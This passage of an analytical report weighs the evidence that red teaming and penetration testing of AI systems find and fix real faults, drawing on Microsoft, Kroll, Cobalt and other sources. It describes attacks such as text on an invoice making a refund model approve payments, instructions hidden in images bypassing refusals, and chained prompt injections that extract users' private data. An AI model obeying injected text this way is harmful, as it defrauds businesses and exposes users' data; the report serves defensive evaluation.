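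Figures for single industries can be based on very few responses. THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) reports that only 6% of education organisations have done AI red teaming. The figure comes from a survey of 225 people in ten industries by Kiteworks, a security vendor. If the industries were equally represented, 6% would be one or two organisations. In Cobalt's report, every survey figure for education is 33%, 67% or 100%, as would be expected with three respondents.

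The answers also depend on whom the survey asks. In the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026*, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently repaired faults by its own deadlines, but only 15% of the people who do the work agreed. Executives may be just as optimistic about how much testing takes place.

### Microsoft's in-house testers

The largest published record from a single team is Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. The clients were Microsoft's own product teams, which were responsible for reducing the risks the testers identified.

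In one operation, the testers scanned the components of a service that used generative AI to process videos and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. An attacker could upload a specially made file to make the server send requests to internal systems that outsiders could not reach. The product team updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. The fault did not involve the learned model and could have occurred on any website that accepts videos. A vulnerability scan might also have flagged the old version, but it would not have shown what an attacker could reach through it.

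This is the only one of the paper's five case studies that reports a repair. Two of the others involve no attacker. In one, the testers posed as people in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. In the other, they asked an image generator for pictures of people at work and counted how often it drew men and women in each role. These checks are reasonable for a developer to run, but they mean a buyer can't assume that "100 products" refers to 100 penetration tests.

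Bullwinkel and colleagues do not say how many weaknesses the team found, how serious they were or how many the product teams fixed. They also do not say how long each operation lasted or what access the testers had. They do report that Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through repeated rounds of attack and repair. The paper is therefore good evidence that such attacks can find real faults, but it does not show how often they do.

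### Refunds, drug advice and password resets

The consultancy Kroll tests AI systems for clients. Its *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) says the firm completed more than 100 assessments of systems with generative AI components in 2025. The paper describes several of the firm's assessments without naming the clients. The last column of the table is an interpretation of those descriptions.

| Client's system | What the testers reported | Where the weakness lay |
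|---|---|---|
| A retailer's refund system, which reads photographs of receipts and invoices | Text laid over an invoice made the system approve a refund instead of sending it to an employee | The model obeyed text in a picture, and the software paid on the model's decision |
| An online pharmacy's assistant, which answers questions from drug fact sheets | The testers got past a filter and made the assistant give inaccurate drug information | The filter and the model |
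| A health insurance app, which writes a personal brochure for each user | The brochure could contain malicious code capable of stealing health data | The software did not make the model's output safe |
| A telephone support line, which asks callers about past transactions before resetting a password | A successful prompt injection could disclose transactions and take over an account | The agent's permissions |

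The refund case resembles the risk that the invented card processor faces from its support agent. The retailer had employees to review doubtful claims, but the attack worked because it kept the claim from reaching them. As with the agent's email tool, ordinary software could limit the damage, in this case by checking the payment record and the amount before issuing a refund.

The support line's agent could see a caller's transactions and reset the password, so hijacking it would have been serious. Unlike in the other three cases, Kroll warns about the design here but does not report a working attack. It also does not say how long each test took, what its testers knew beforehand or whether the clients fixed the faults.

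### Faults that other checks missed

Microsoft's testers examined a model that accepted both text and pictures. It usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but it often complied when the testers put the malicious instructions into a picture as text. Someone who had tested only typed requests would have concluded that the model's safeguards worked fairly well.

In another operation, testers combined several weaknesses. They used prompt injections in a language with little training text to learn which internal functions an application had. They then planted instructions that led the model to write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. A team might have found nothing wrong if it had examined only the servers, or just a harmless-looking disclosure of function names if it had examined only the model. Galinkin similarly argues for testing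 the full system as deployed, since the steps before and after a model can correct or amplify its errors.

In Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), 78% of the security teams surveyed said that fully automated scanners had missed critical faults. The teams must have learned of those faults some other way, perhaps from a human tester or an attacker. But the figure doesn't show how many faults the scanners caught that people would have missed, and Cobalt sells human testing.

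These cases answer only part of the question, because they don't show that penetration testing adds to the owner's own checks. Neither Microsoft nor Kroll lists what the owner's scans, code reviews and benchmarks had already found in the same system alongside what the testers added.

### Whether the model or its software is to blame

The mix of faults that testers find seems to have changed within two years, at least in Cobalt's tests of applications built on language models. The table shows each kind of fault as a share of all findings.

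| Kind of fault | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection: an attacker's text reaches a database as a command | 19.4% | Not listed |
| Insecure output handling: other software trusts what the model writes | 14.5% | 10.2% |
| Prompt injection | 11.5% | 37.6% |
| Stored cross-site scripting: a website saves an attacker's script and runs it in other visitors' browsers | 9.7% | Not listed |

In 2024, the three faults in ordinary software made up almost 44% of the findings, nearly four times the share of prompt injection. By 2026, prompt injection was by far the most common fault on Cobalt's list. Part of the increase may be real, since more applications now read outsiders' text and act on it, but testers have also had two more years to learn how to look for prompt injection. The 2026 list covers only faults specific to AI applications, so it doesn't show whether SQL injection has become rarer.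 Cobalt says AI applications remain just as vulnerable to it.

Actual breaches appear to come more from the surrounding software. In IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*, more than 20% of organisations worldwide reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). IBM sells security services, and its figures depend on what victims could establish afterwards. Victims can find evidence of a stolen password in their logs but may never notice that a model followed a hostile instruction.

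Separating faults in the model from faults in the software around it helps an owner decide who should repair them, but many attacks depend on both. The retailer's refund attack worked only because the model followed instructions written in a picture and the software let it approve a payment.

### How serious the faults are, and how many get fixed

CyberCX, a security company owned by Accenture, found at least one severe fault in half of its 2025 penetration tests of AI applications, almost double the rate for ordinary web applications (CyberCX, 2026). The company attributes this to organisations adopting AI quickly and without the usual controls. It has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, and its announcement omits the number of AI tests behind the figure.

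The Cyentia Institute analysed more than 16,500 of Cobalt's penetration tests. Testers rated 32% of the findings in AI and language model applications as high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Cobalt calls this a "2.7x risk multiplier", but the share also rises when testers report fewer minor faults, so it does not measure how dangerous a system is. If a test of an ordinary website finds 25 faults and a test of a chatbot finds nine, and three are serious in each case, the shares are 12% and 33%.

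CyberCX's figure avoids this difficulty because it counts tests instead of findings. Both companies' figures could still be high if customers send their riskiest AI systems for testing first. Outside analysis of Cobalt's data reduces the risk of arithmetic errors, but Cobalt's own testers assigned the severity ratings, and Cobalt is the institute's partner in the report.

The institute found that customers had fixed only 38% of the high-risk findings in AI applications, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest share for any type of test. Cobalt puts the share for programming interfaces at 77%. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, its chief technology officer, Gunter Ollman, attributes the low rate largely to faults in the models themselves, which customers often cannot fix. His explanation is plausible for firms that rent their models, but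 they can still restrict what a model can read and do. Some findings may therefore remain unfixed more because of cost or lack of attention than because a fix is technically impossible.

Cobalt also reports that the median time to repair a high-risk AI fault rose from 19 days to 36. It considers this a good sign, because teams that once fixed only the easy faults have moved on to harder ones. That could be right, since the repair rate rose too. However, Cobalt's 2025 report describes the 19 days as a mean, so the two figures may not be comparable. Both figures also exclude unrepaired faults, which are still the majority.

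### Bounties and public contests

HackerOne runs bug bounties for other companies. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* (2026), the number of valid AI-related reports on its platform has more than tripled since 2024. Outsiders are therefore finding real faults in AI systems after release. The increase doesn't show that the systems are getting worse, because companies also run many more of them. In HackerOne's survey, 94% of respondents had more AI systems than a year before.

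Gray Swan's prompt injection contest produced a much more useful record than any of the commissioned tests described here, because the organisers published the numbers of participants, attempts and successes, along with the judging rules. A company that orders a private test could demand the same figures from its testers and publish them after fixing the faults.

Outsiders who attack an AI system without the owner's permission take a legal risk. In many countries, unauthorised access to a computer is a crime even if the intruder plans to report what they find, and a supplier can close the account of anyone who breaks its terms of use. A bounty permits only the attacks within its scope. Tesla's, for instance, did not cover the use of stickers to steer its car into the wrong lane. Owners can promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and the promise is most useful if it covers attempts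 to deceive a model as well as to break into a server. However, it does not bind prosecutors or the company that supplies the model.

### Whether red teaming is theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed recent red-teaming exercises in the AI industry and the research literature. They concluded that companies and policymakers who present red teaming as a remedy for every risk come close to "security theater", a display of security that protects nobody. They accept that red teaming may work well in private, but argue that the public definitions are too vague for outsiders to tell. They propose questions to guide future exercises.

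Microsoft's record provides some evidence that testing is more than a display, since a product team changed a service after testers showed that it was vulnerable. Bullwinkel and colleagues are also modest about what their work can achieve. They expect testing to make attacks more expensive, ideally so that they cost more than the attacker would gain, and say that securing AI systems will never be complete. But Microsoft chose which five cases to publish, so readers cannot judge how typical they are.

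Secrecy makes the charge hard to refute. A client has good reasons to keep a report confidential, especially before it has fixed the faults, because criminals could use the report to exploit them. Those reasons weaken once the faults are fixed, and they never applied to details such as the number of attempts, the testers' access or the categories they left out. Publishing these details would help attackers little and would let customers distinguish a month of skilled attacks from an afternoon with an automated tool.

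The tested company usually chooses and pays the tester. A tester who wants to be hired again may avoid embarrassing the client, particularly if the client needs a clean report for a regulator or customer. Security firms may have the opposite incentive when they publish industry-wide statistics, since alarming numbers attract new clients. A reader might therefore reasonably suspect that reports for single clients understate the problems and that industry-wide reports overstate them.

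Some firms also advise on the systems they test. Kroll says it helps clients fine-tune and validate the restrictions on their AI systems during design. This may prevent faults more cheaply than testing after release. But if the same firm later attacked the finished system, it would be judging its own advice. A buyer could prevent this with a contract clause like the PCI rule that bars assessors from testing systems they helped install or maintain.

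### The missing comparison

None of this evidence shows that tested AI systems suffer fewer successful attacks than untested ones. HackerOne comes closest with its headline that 89% of organisations that lack testing report more frequent AI-related attacks. Without the corresponding figure for organisations that do test, readers can't judge the effect of testing. IT Brief New Zealand instead interprets the 89% as the share of all organisations that lack comprehensive testing. HackerOne also derives a "gap" of 28 points by subtracting the 66% who test most of their systems from the 94% who have more systems than last year. The two percentages measure different things, so their difference has no clear meaning.

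The evidence for conventional software is somewhat better because it includes later outcomes. Kumar and colleagues report that after Microsoft introduced a systematic security process for its programmers, reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of its database software. However, these figures compare different products from different years, and the process included much more than penetration testing.

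Incidents involving AI systems would be difficult to count. In Cobalt's survey, one in five organisations said they had experienced a security incident involving a language model, but 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer. Organisations that test their systems may also monitor them more closely and so notice more attacks, and those with the most dangerous systems probably test more. Both effects would make testing look harmful.

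A large company could avoid most of these problems with an experiment. Suppose it has 40 AI agents and plans to test them all within a year. It could pick 20 at random to test first and repair what the testers find. It could then hire a second team to attack all 40, with the same number of attempts on each, without telling the team which agents had already been tested. If the second team broke into 15 of the untested agents and 6 of the tested ones, the company would have good evidence that the first round of testing and repair had made its agents harder to attack.
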